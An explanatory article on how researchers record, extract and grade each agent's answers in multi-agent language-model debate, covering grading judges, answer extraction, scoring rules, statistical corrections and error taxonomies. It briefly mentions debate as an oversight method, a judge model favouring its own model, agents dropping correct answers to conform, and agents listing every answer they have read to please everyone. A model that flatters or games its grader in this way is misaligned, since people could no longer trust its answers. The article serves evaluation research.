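# Evaluating individual answers from language models in multi-agent debate with automated judges and error taxonomies

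## Debate between language models and how its answers are evaluated

In multi-agent debate, several language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over one or more rounds. Each participant is called an agent. The agents may be different models or copies of one model, which give different answers because a model's output varies from run to run. A rule, often a majority vote, then turns their answers into one answer for the group. Researchers mostly use debate to get better answers than a single model gives, and mostly measure it by how often the group's final answer is right.

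A more detailed evaluation examines each individual answer, meaning the answer one agent gives at one point in the debate. A language model outside the debate compares each one with the answer that the question set treats as correct. The evaluators then sort the wrong answers into a fixed list of error types. This takes more work than scoring the group and can go wrong in more places.

### How a debate runs

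Debate usually has four steps: initial answers, exchange, revision and decision. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) set out the procedure formally in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. Each agent first receives only the question and writes an initial answer, normally preceded by some reasoning. In every later round, each agent receives the question again with every agent's previous response, including its own, and writes a new response. After the last round, the answer that most agents give becomes the group's answer. With N agents and T rounds of revision, a debate produces N × (T + 1) individual answers and one group answer. Wynn and colleagues used three agents and two rounds of revision, so each debate produced nine individual answers before the final answer they scored.

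*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the steps with a school word problem about the total number of gems in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 595, which the second agent gets on its first attempt. The first agent guesses the number of rubies and answers 225. After reading the other solution, it corrects the number of rubies to 140 but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560. It reaches 595 on its third attempt.

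The decision step varies most from study to study. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compares several decision rules. One ends the debate as soon as an option has a majority, another when the agents are unanimous, and a third when the entropy of their answers falls below a threshold. A fourth picks the answer that agents state with the highest average confidence. With seven copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ten-option exam questions, the unanimity rule scored 51.4% and the entropy rule 53.8%. The gap is small for 100 questions, but the rules were compared on the same debates. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports larger effects. Consensus rules did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks, and voting rules did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks.

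### Where the procedure came from

Debate between AI systems began with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they could not check directly. In this zero-sum game, two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, and the paper states that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

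In May 2023 two groups used debate to produce answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) distinguishes this purpose, "answer generation", from "oversight". Du and colleagues used copies of ChatGPT with no assigned sides and no referee. The revision prompt contained little more than the other agents' solutions and a request for an updated response. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. On school mathematics the figures were 85%, 77% and 81%, respectively.

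A model that reviews its own answer tends to stick to it, even when the answer is wrong. To counter this, Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, prompted the second debater to disagree with the first. A third model decides after each round whether the debaters have reached a correct solution. If they have not within three rounds, it extracts an answer from the whole transcript. On 200 arithmetic questions whose obvious answers are wrong, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% when it voted over several sampled answers, and 37.0% in debate.

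These models are several generations old, and the gains have not held up well against stricter comparisons. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer seven sets of questions. A single copy averaged 72%, the best form of debate 74%, and a majority vote over the initial answers 77%. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern across 23 models. Debate beat a single agent on three of four tasks, but lost that advantage against a vote over nine independent samples from the same model. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion was already present in the agents' initial answers, which researchers need to keep along with the final answer to detect this.

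### What the group's score leaves out

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok et al., 2026) reports that most studies of debate still score only the final answer. In the gem problem, the group would get one mark for its correct answer, the same as if both agents had known the total from the start. The score does not show that one agent needed three attempts, or that its second mistake differed from its first.

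A debate can end in a wrong answer even when some agents gave the correct one along the way. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) examines 100 hard arithmetic problems that ten copies of the model Ministral got wrong in debate but right when each copy revised alone. In 96 of them at least one agent was correct in the first round of debate, and in 56 a majority was. Because the problems were selected as ones the model could solve, these shares do not carry over to failed debates in general. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, read a random sample of 100 failed debates by hand. In 17, a correct answer had come up but the final step missed it.

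Agents also abandon right answers during debate. In tests of only three fairly weak models, Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Agreement at the end of a debate is poor evidence that the agents kept their right answers. Batra (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate with a control in which each agent reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the initial answers, but it produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than the control did.

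Different models tend to make different mistakes, which can be an advantage. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of models whether a given response contained an error. They calculated that if a referee always sided with whichever model was right, errors would fall by 18% to 77% compared with the better model of each pair. No real debate has such a perfect referee, but the figure gives an idea of how much knowledge is spread across the individual answers, and it can't be calculated from group scores.

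A correct answer can come with a wrong explanation. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) describe three agents that all recommend the right drug for a dangerously slow heartbeat but explain how it works in three ways that cannot all be true. Grading individual answers would not catch this, because all three would pass. Error types apply only to wrong answers, so the bad explanations would also go unlabelled.

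### Two kinds of judge

The literature uses the word "judge" for two quite different jobs.

A debate judge is a person or model that picks the outcome as part of the debate procedure. Examples are the human in the 2018 proposal and the third model that Liang and colleagues added. Bilgin and colleagues tested a more elaborate version, in which the model GPT-5-mini scores each agent's argument from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, including factual grounding, logical structure and the handling of counterarguments. It averages the total scores of the agents supporting each candidate answer, and the answer with the highest average leads. A debate judge has to work from the arguments, because there would be no need for a debate if it already had the correct answer.

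A grading judge is a language model outside the debate that grades answers for the evaluators. When it evaluates individual answers, it is given the correct answer. In an early example, described in their appendix, Du and colleagues had agents write short biographies of computer scientists, then showed ChatGPT each biography with a fact from Wikipedia and asked whether the two were consistent, with yes, no or uncertain as the possible answers. Li and colleagues used xVerify, a model built for checking answers. Some experiments use one model to judge the debate and another to grade it. In Keramati and colleagues' experiment, one model reads the finished debate and produces the group's answer, and a separate model then scores each agent on the quality of its reasoning rather than marking its answer right or wrong.

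The distinction matters because mistakes in the two jobs have different consequences. When a debate judge picks the wrong side, the group gives a wrong answer, and a sound evaluation will count it as one. When a grading judge errs, the group's answer is unchanged but its score is wrong. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4, as debate judge, preferred the debater running on GPT-4, by 136 to 52 when that debater spoke against the first answer and by 120 to 77 when it spoke for it. They read this as bias, although GPT-4 was also the better translator on this task, so some of those wins may be deserved. Such a bias in a debate judge shows up as lower accuracy, but in a grading judge it would distort the accuracy figure itself, and nobody would notice unless people checked the grades.

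### Three wrong answers to one question

In an example debate, three agents answer the question "Which living mammals lay eggs?" The reference answer, which the question set treats as correct, is "the platypus and the echidnas". All three agents' initial answers are wrong.

| Agent | Initial answer | Verdict | Provisional error label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the platypus | Incorrect | Knowledge gap |
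| B | Mammals never lay eggs | Incorrect | Overgeneralisation |
| C | A list of mammals that eat eggs | Incorrect | Misreading |

The verdict is the grading judge's decision on one answer, usually just "correct" or "incorrect". Agent A's answer is the closest call because it rightly includes the platypus, but the word "only" wrongly excludes the echidnas. A's near miss and C's list count the same when verdicts are tallied.

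The error label adds to the verdict by giving the type of error in a single wrong answer. The type comes from an error taxonomy, a fixed list of error types with definitions. A knowledge gap is an error made because the model lacks a fact it needed, and A seems not to know about echidnas. An overgeneralisation applies a rule to a case it does not cover. B applies the rule that mammals bear live young, which holds for nearly all of them, to the few exceptions. A misreading answers a different question from the one asked, as C does with a list that may be entirely true.

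These labels are provisional, most obviously A's. The model may have learned that echidnas lay eggs but left them out, which would make the error an omission, and the written answer would be the same.

Suppose the agents exchange answers, and B and C both adopt A's answer, "only the platypus". An evaluator who looks only at the final answer finds one wrong answer and perhaps one knowledge gap. The evaluator misses B's misapplied rule, C's misreading, and the evidence that the exchange corrected both. Error labels for single answers also differ from labels for whole debates, such as the one Li and colleagues use for a correct agent that gives in to a mistaken group. That label describes what happened between the agents, but not why the mistaken agents were wrong in the first place.

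The evaluation of individual answers follows a sequence of six steps:

1. Record what each agent answers, before the exchange and after it.
2. Grade each recorded answer against the reference answer.
3. Check the grader, by having people mark a sample of the same answers and measuring how well the two agree.
4. Label each wrong answer with a type from the taxonomy.
5. Check the labels, both for whether different raters choose the same one and for whether it names the real cause.
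6. Total the verdicts and labels over the whole question set, allowing for the error rates that the checks turned up.

The third step comes before the fourth because grading mistakes affect how errors are labelled. Suppose a fourth agent answers "the platypus and the spiny anteaters". Spiny anteater is another name for the echidna, so the answer is correct, but a grading judge that doesn't recognise the synonym will mark it wrong. Whoever labels the errors will then have to choose an error type for a correct answer.

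## Recording each model's answer before, during and after a debate

Evaluators first record each agent's answer at every stage. If they keep only the last round, they can't tell whether an agent knew the answer or copied it.

### Which answer to grade

Only the initial answer shows what a model can do alone. Every later answer depends partly on what the other agents wrote, so the same model can score higher or lower when it debates different agents. To compare models or find gaps in a model's knowledge, evaluators should grade the initial answer. Answers from the middle rounds show when an agent changed its answer and in which direction. The last answer shows what the agent produces after the full debate.

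Most later answers may repeat earlier ones. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, agents switched options in only 4.1–5.2% of turns. An agent's accuracy can't change unless it switches options.

The reasoning that an agent writes in a later round is weak evidence of why it changed its answer. Batra forced agents to answer right after they read the others' messages, before they wrote any reasoning in response. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during debate, the forced answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. Two other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. An evaluator who labels an error from the reasoning in a later round may therefore be labelling a justification that the agent wrote after adopting another agent's answer.

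### Extracting the answer from the text

An agent usually writes some reasoning before its answer, so evaluators have to extract the answer. Many use a simple program that looks for a pattern, such as the last number in the text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three extraction rules to the same Qwen3-8B outputs on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Taking the last number gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases like "answer is" or a closing equation, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up an intermediate step.

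The choice of extraction method can reverse the result of a comparison. Choi and colleagues told each agent to end with its answer in curly brackets. On GSM8K, a majority vote over the initial answers then scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original debate experiments, the vote scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. Some of the early gains credited to debate may have come from revision making answers easier to extract.

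Extraction is harder in later rounds because agents often discuss one another's answers before giving their own, so a rule-based extractor may pick up another agent's answer. A language model can extract the answer instead, and usually does it well. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked 100 responses to logic problems and found that its extractor was 98–99% accurate. The one clear error was a missed revision partway through a response, and such revisions are common in debates.

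Extraction can also have a high average success rate but fail almost completely for one model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching failed on 97.6% of the smallest EuroLLM model's answers to one set of science questions, and on 0.0% of the next larger model's. In a debate between different models, such a failure would make one agent appear to get almost every question wrong. Evaluators should save the full text along with the extracted answer so that they can repeat the extraction if a rule is faulty.

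### Abstentions and unreadable answers

A response may contain no extractable answer because the agent declined to answer, ignored the required format, or reached the output length limit. These cases need separate labels in the record because they mean different things.

An abstention can be the right response. Batra's question set includes 100 questions that call for one, such as "when did the siege end", which doesn't specify a siege. On an answerable question, an abstention earns no credit, but it isn't a false statement, and error types such as overgeneralisation don't apply to it.

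Researchers disagree about how to score answers that a parser can't read. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out of the accuracy calculation. Its parser succeeded on 98.7% of 500 responses checked by hand, and nearly half of the failures contained several contradictory answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts unreadable answers as wrong, on the grounds that following the format is partly a test of the model. Under that policy, the small model Gemma-3-4B failed 97.99% of Korean questions because its answers couldn't be read, whatever their content. A better extraction rule brought the share of unreadable answers below 15% for every model, so most of those Gemma-3-4B answers were readable.

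The policy for counting unreadable answers can change a score a great deal. If 80 of 100 answers are readable and 60 of those are correct, accuracy is 60% when the unreadable ones count as wrong and 75% when they are left out. Reporting both figures, along with the number of unreadable answers, is safest.

Length limits cause many of these failures. Verma found that a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut off 59.2% of Qwen3-8B's responses to GSM8K, and accuracy was 51.55%. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off only 0.2%, and accuracy was 93.18%. In a debate, length limits can affect some rounds more than others. The protocol that Batra adapted allowed 512 tokens, which cut off 28–50% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses before the final answer, so he raised the limit to 2,048. Even then, unreadable answers were most common in the first round. Counting them as wrong made debate look about three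 percentage points better than the initial vote, but the gain was about one point or less on questions where every answer was readable. If an agent's first answer is unreadable and a later one is correct, the agent appears to have corrected a mistake, although it may have been right from the start.

### Several answers to one question

Because a model's output varies, one initial answer is a noisy measure of whether it can answer a question correctly. Evaluators need to ask the question several times before concluding that the model lacks a fact. A debate among copies of one model provides several initial answers without extra sampling, whereas a debate among different models provides only one from each.

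Answers to the same question are related, so each one does not count as a separate test. All the agents tend to fail on a hard question, and after an exchange they may fail because they copied one another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that treating such grouped results as independent gives the wrong standard error, the usual measure of how far a score might be off by chance.

The design effect, a correction from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, measures the size of the problem. With n answers per question and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the design effect is 1 + ρ(n − 1). For example, a debate with three agents and two rounds of revision produces nine answers per question, or 9,000 answers to 1,000 questions. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5, and the 9,000 answers carry as much information as 1,800 independent ones. At 60% accuracy,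 the standard error is then about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if all the answers are treated as independent. Each added agent helps less, and with ρ at 0.5, the answers to one question never carry more information than two independent answers, however many agents take part.

Debate raises the correlation. Batra applied the same formula to groups of three agents and found that after three rounds of debate, a group was worth 1.07 independent voters for all three models tested. Groups whose agents had reconsidered alone were worth 1.27 to 1.62.

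The remedy is to treat the question as the unit of analysis. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing questions at random, each with all its answers. Batra did this 2,000 times for each estimate.

### Answers lost and answers repaired

Each agent's result on a question falls into one of four groups, depending on whether its answers before and after the debate are correct. Let a be the initial accuracy, c the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and r the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. The example uses a = 0.60, c = 0.10 and r = 0.20.

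| | Correct after | Incorrect after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | a(1 − c) = 0.54 | ac = 0.06 | 0.60 |
| **Incorrect before** | (1 − a)r = 0.08 | (1 − a)(1 − r) = 0.32 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The new accuracy is the sum of the first column:

new accuracy = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)r = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)r − ac. Accuracy stays the same when the two terms are equal, so r/c = a/(1 − a), or equivalently a = r/(r + c). In the example, that point is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. With the same c and r, agents that start at 60% gain two points, while agents that start at 80% lose four because they have more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. At 90% initial accuracy, agents must fix wrong answers at nine times the rate at which they lose correct ones to keep accuracy from falling.

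*HCP-MAD* (2026) reports results for ordinary debate on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Of all responses, 66.81% stayed correct, 14.85% went from correct to incorrect, 6.11% went from incorrect to correct and 12.23% stayed incorrect. Accuracy therefore fell from 81.66% to 72.92%, even though agents lost only 18% of their correct answers and fixed 33% of their incorrect ones. At those rates, debate would have helped only agents that started below about 65% accuracy. The paper proposes a competing form of debate, so its ordinary-debate baseline may be weaker than it could be, but the same calculation would apply to a stronger one.

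The formula describes the average agent, whose accuracy can differ from that of the group's vote. On arithmetic, the five Qwen2.5-7B agents in Choi and colleagues' experiments averaged 49% accuracy in the second round, while the majority vote reached 76%. This can happen when the agents that are wrong give different answers, so the correct answer still gets the most votes.

A model's c and r can also vary from one debate to another. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. The same agent may be much less likely to keep a correct answer when outnumbered.

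Some answers would change even without debate. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of being right on every question and answers again without considering the other agents' responses. On average, it will get 40% of its correct answers wrong the second time and 60% of its wrong answers right, so its accuracy will stay at 60%. To measure the effect of debate, evaluators need a control like Batra's, in which agents reconsider alone. Grading mistakes can also make an answer seem to change between right and wrong when it didn't, and evaluators have to allow for this when they total the results.

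The table doesn't show when an agent moves from one incorrect answer to a better but still incorrect one. In the example about egg-laying mammals, agent B moved from "mammals never lay eggs" to "only the platypus". The second answer is much closer to the truth, but B counts as unchanged because both answers are incorrect.

### Wynn and colleagues' experiment

Wynn and colleagues used such transitions to study why debates fail. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in ten groups of three. Some groups contained copies of one model, and others mixed strong and weak models. The questions came from CommonSenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and from MMLU and GSM8K. For each dataset, they took 100 random questions and averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds. The agents debated for two rounds after giving their initial answers. Here are half of the groups,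 with the accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate, in per cent.

| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

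Across ten groups and three question sets, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons. It fell in every group on CommonSenseQA, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. Standard errors are as high as about four points, so many of the changes are within statistical noise, but losses of 8 to 12 points in several groups with weak models are harder to attribute to noise.

The paper's bar charts show how often agents switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one, but the text gives no percentages. Most agents that started wrong stayed wrong. Agents switched from correct to incorrect more often than the reverse, and these losses were larger in the second round than in the first. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed. When agents were told that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, the losses didn't shrink, and in many cases they grew.

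These results show that accuracy often fell during debate, but they don't fully show that the other agents caused the drop. Wynn and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the initial answers, but had no control group in which agents revised alone.

### Debate compared with a vote on the initial answers

A vote on the initial answers is the natural baseline for debate, because it uses only answers the debate has already produced. Batra's experiment is one of the cleaner comparisons, since it includes both this vote and the control. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds. On questions where every answer was readable, accuracy went from 88.0% to 89.2% with Qwen3.5-9B and from 77.3% to 77.8% with Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-4-E4B also gained 1.2 points. The Llama gain is small enough to be chance. Llama's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6%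 on knowledge questions.

The strongest evidence for debate comes from questions on which the vote is undecided. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared voting and debate with the same maximum output of 960 tokens per question. The vote used three separate samples, not the debaters' initial answers. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, debate scored 43.7% and the vote 40.3% with Llama-3.1-8B. All of that advantage came from the 74 questions on which the three samples all differed, where debate scored 35% and the vote 16%. On the other questions, debate did slightly worse than the vote. With a second model, Ministral 3 8B, debate scored lower than the vote overall (47.0% to 49.0%) but higher where the samples all differed (25% to 19%).

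On GSM8K with Llama, the same debate scored far lower than the vote, 60.7% against 83.3%. Each debater had only 192 tokens for its initial answer, which may have been too few for mathematics. With Ministral, debate scored higher than the vote, 79.3% against 74.7%, but a single answer generated without random sampling scored 90.7%. Hu and colleagues suspect that their sampling settings lowered the vote's score with Ministral.

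Debate uses more tokens than having agents revise alone, because agents have to read one another's reasoning. In *The Cost of Consensus*, it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, with equal or lower accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from small models, but Choi and colleagues also tried three GPT-4 agents on four question sets, and the results of voting and debate never differed by more than about 1.5 points.

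Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for such small differences. In their model, an agent keeps a weight for each possible answer and chooses among them in proportion to the weights. Reading an answer increases that answer's weight. If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, its expected chance of being right stays the same from one round to the next, which makes the process a martingale. The transition table would then show, on average, as many answers changing from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

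This basic model counts answers and ignores the quality of the arguments, which is what debate is supposed to add. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a 2025 model in which debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions, such as a correct answer being present at the start. Both results can be valid because they rest on different assumptions. Which model fits a real debate depends on whether correct arguments persuade agents more often than wrong ones do, which c and r measure when a control is available.

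## Grading an answer against a reference answer

Counting how many answers change from correct to wrong during a debate, and how many change from wrong to correct, requires a verdict on every answer. An experiment can produce thousands of answers, more than most research groups can grade by hand. A grading judge gives a verdict on one answer per call.

### One grading call

The grading judge receives the question, the reference answer, the agent's answer and a set of rules. A short prompt could read:

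> Decide whether the answer matches the reference answer to the question. Rely on the reference, not on your own view of the subject. Label the answer "Correct" if it contains everything in the reference, in any wording, and nothing that conflicts with it. Extra detail is allowed. Label it "Incorrect" if it leaves out part of the reference, conflicts with it or answers a different question. Label it "Not attempted" if it declines to answer or is too vague to check. If the reference lists alternatives, any one of them is enough. Reply with one label.

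The evaluator adds the question "Which living mammals lay eggs?", the reference "the platypus and the echidnas", and one agent's answer. All three initial answers from the example debate are graded incorrect. Agent A's "only the platypus" omits the echidnas and also rules them out. B's "mammals never lay eggs" contradicts the reference, and C's list of mammals that eat eggs answers a different question. Matching an answer to the reference still requires some knowledge of the subject, such as that "spiny anteaters" are echidnas.

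Published prompts differ in how they treat extra detail. The prompt in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) requires an answer to contain at least as much information as the reference but allows it to be more specific, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog". Under the prompt in *Cortex* (2026), an answer also fails if it adds a false claim. If the reference is "the platypus and the echidnas", an agent that answers "the platypus, the echidnas and the kangaroos" should fail under the second prompt but could pass under the first, which mainly checks that nothing is missing. The stricter rule is better for debates, where an agent may try to please everyone by listing all the answers it has read.

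The prompts also differ in how they label vague answers. The *Cortex* prompt labels an answer "not attempted" if it is too vague to make a factual claim. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reserves that label for empty answers and abstentions, and grades even a random guess as correct or incorrect. If an agent first answers "some Australian animals" and later names the right two, the later answer counts as correcting a mistake under the second prompt, but as a first attempt under the *Cortex* prompt.

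Hedging usually doesn't change an answer's grade. Many evaluators reuse a prompt from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In the prompt's worked examples, which *SealQA* (2025) reprints, an answer that correctly names Barack Obama's children is accepted even though the model adds that it isn't sure. Wrong statements are still graded incorrect when they are hedged.

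Numerical answers need a tolerance. Chandak and colleagues allowed a relative error of less than 1%. The SimpleQA prompt asks for agreement to the last significant figure of the reference, which led to inconsistent grades. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a model grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses on which the grades disagreed most. One question asked how many stars an astronomer could classify per hour. The reference was 200, and the response said three per minute, or 180 per hour. The researchers replaced the general rule with an explicit range for each number, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4%.

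Some questions have several accepted answers. In one example in the SimpleQA prompt, either the number or the title of a television episode is correct. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives the grading judge only the "best answer" from each question's list and relies on the judge to recognise equivalents. That can work for synonyms, but not for correct answers that differ in meaning from the best one.

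The grading judge can reply with a label alone or with a label and an explanation. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, tried both on 100 answers, and the majority verdict of three models agreed with people equally well either way. Explanations still help a person who later checks the verdicts. If the reply contains no usable label, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* counts the answer as not attempted. This attributes the grading judge's failure to the agent, so it's better to repeat the call.

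### Two labels, three labels or a scale

A verdict of correct or incorrect is the easiest to total, and it fits directly into the table of answers before and after debate. Its main drawback is that "I don't know" gets the same mark as a false answer.

A "not attempted" label separates abstentions from wrong answers. SimpleQA's score is the harmonic mean, 2pq/(p + q), of the share of all questions answered correctly (p) and the share of attempted questions answered correctly (q). An agent with 60 correct answers, 20 incorrect ones and 20 abstentions has p = 0.60 and q = 0.75, so it scores about 0.67. If it had guessed wrongly instead of abstaining, it would score 0.60. In a debate, the third label adds a row and a column to the before-and-after table of grades, because an agent can also move from an abstention to a wrong answer.

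Point scales give partial credit. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, grade the same answers with two labels, on a five-point scale, and on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was almost the same, at 0.112 for two labels and 0.116 for each scale, but the scales were better at ranking. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the five-point scale would rank the correct one higher about 93% of the time, compared with 89% for two labels when ties count as half.

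A finer scale isn't necessarily better. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), language models and twelve graduate students rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models' ratings agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale. The ratings covered qualities such as helpfulness, where degrees make more sense than they do for a short factual answer. Evaluators who use a scale in a debate must also choose the score at which an answer counts as correct before they can say that an agent abandoned a correct answer or fixed a wrong one. For short answers, two or three labels are usually enough.

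### Matching the reference and judging unaided

A judge with a reference answer only has to check whether the answer being graded matches it. Without a reference, the judge has to produce the correct answer itself, which may be as hard as answering the question.

Chandak and colleagues compared the two tasks and several forms of multiple choice. They started with the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check by fixed rules. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the problems and treated the program's verdicts as correct. The table shows each method's agreement with the program in Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters always agree.

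| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer unaided | 0.72 |
| Tested model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Tested model picks from a list of options | 0.26 |

A model with 1.7 billion parameters graded much better with the reference answer than a model almost 400 times its size did without it. Multiple choice did worst of these five because the tested model could often pick the right option when it couldn't produce the answer itself. False credit of this kind made up 85% of multiple choice's errors.

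In the fourth row, having the model accept or reject each option gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, yet pi was only 0.43. The totals were close because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. A method can therefore get the total nearly right while misgrading many individual answers, which is a problem for the study of losses and repairs because it depends on the individual verdicts.

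Mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, so Chandak and colleagues also tested questions with answers in words. They took these from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B answered without seeing the answer options. Two of the researchers independently graded about 800 responses from each set, using web searches and calculators.

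They then kept only 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Both sets were written as multiple choice. Without the options, many questions either don't make clear how specific the answer should be or have several correct answers, only one of which was among the options, so a correct response might not match the reference answer. Both researchers had to agree that a question was specific enough and had only one correct answer, apart from rewordings.

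On the remaining questions, the larger recent models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Scout agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges that graded without the reference answer did clearly worse. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini graded this way, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted. These results apply to questions suited to matching. The filter removed many questions in law, psychology and history, which left a set weighted towards science and mathematics. The human graders also compared responses with the reference, so a judge could score well by agreeing with the reference even where it was wrong.

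A larger test, *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), supports the main finding. It pairs each of 1,000 questions from 41 sources with one correct and one incorrect answer, labelled by at least two people. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the answers correctly when given the reference answer and 78.9% without it. Most of the other models also lost 5 to 19 percentage points without the reference. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, which scored about 44% either way, below the 50% expected from guessing.

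Qwen3-1.7B, a very small grading judge that did well on MATH, graded only 81.1% of the answers in VerifyBench correctly. Half of those answers are correct, so its Scott's pi is at most 0.62. A harder version contains 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. The best systems reached 87.9% on it, while GPT-4o reached 72.6%, barely above the 70.9% a grader would get by marking everything incorrect. Evaluators should therefore test a grading judge on the kinds of answers their own debates produce.

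Judging an answer without a reference is sometimes easier than comparing it with one. For example, if a question asks for any network of points that contains a loop, infinitely many answers are correct. Finding a loop in the answer is simpler than checking whether the answer is equivalent to a particular reference network.

### String matching and language models

The cheapest grader is a program that compares the answer's text with the reference. Feng and colleagues tested several such programs and language models as graders of answers from five question-answering systems. Without seeing the references, people looked up the facts and labelled 384 of the answers correct or incorrect. The table shows how much credit each method withheld from correct answers and gave to incorrect ones, as a percentage of full credit.

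| Method | Withheld from correct answers | Given to incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Answer contains a reference | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| Language model, two labels | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Language model, five points | 16.1% | 7.1% |
| Language model with retrieved facts | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Exact matching rejects most correct answers because agents write in sentences and paraphrase. But it almost never accepts a wrong answer, so evaluators can accept exact matches automatically and send only the rest to a language model. In VerifyBench, a rule-based checker correctly graded 85.6% of numerical answers but only 51.6% of free-text answers, which is close to guessing.

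Language models given the reference answer look worse in Feng and colleagues' test than in Chandak and colleagues', largely because the standards differ. Feng and colleagues asked whether an answer was true, and their reference lists were incomplete. They estimate that about 30% of the answers the original dataset marks as incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks as correct are wrong. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong.

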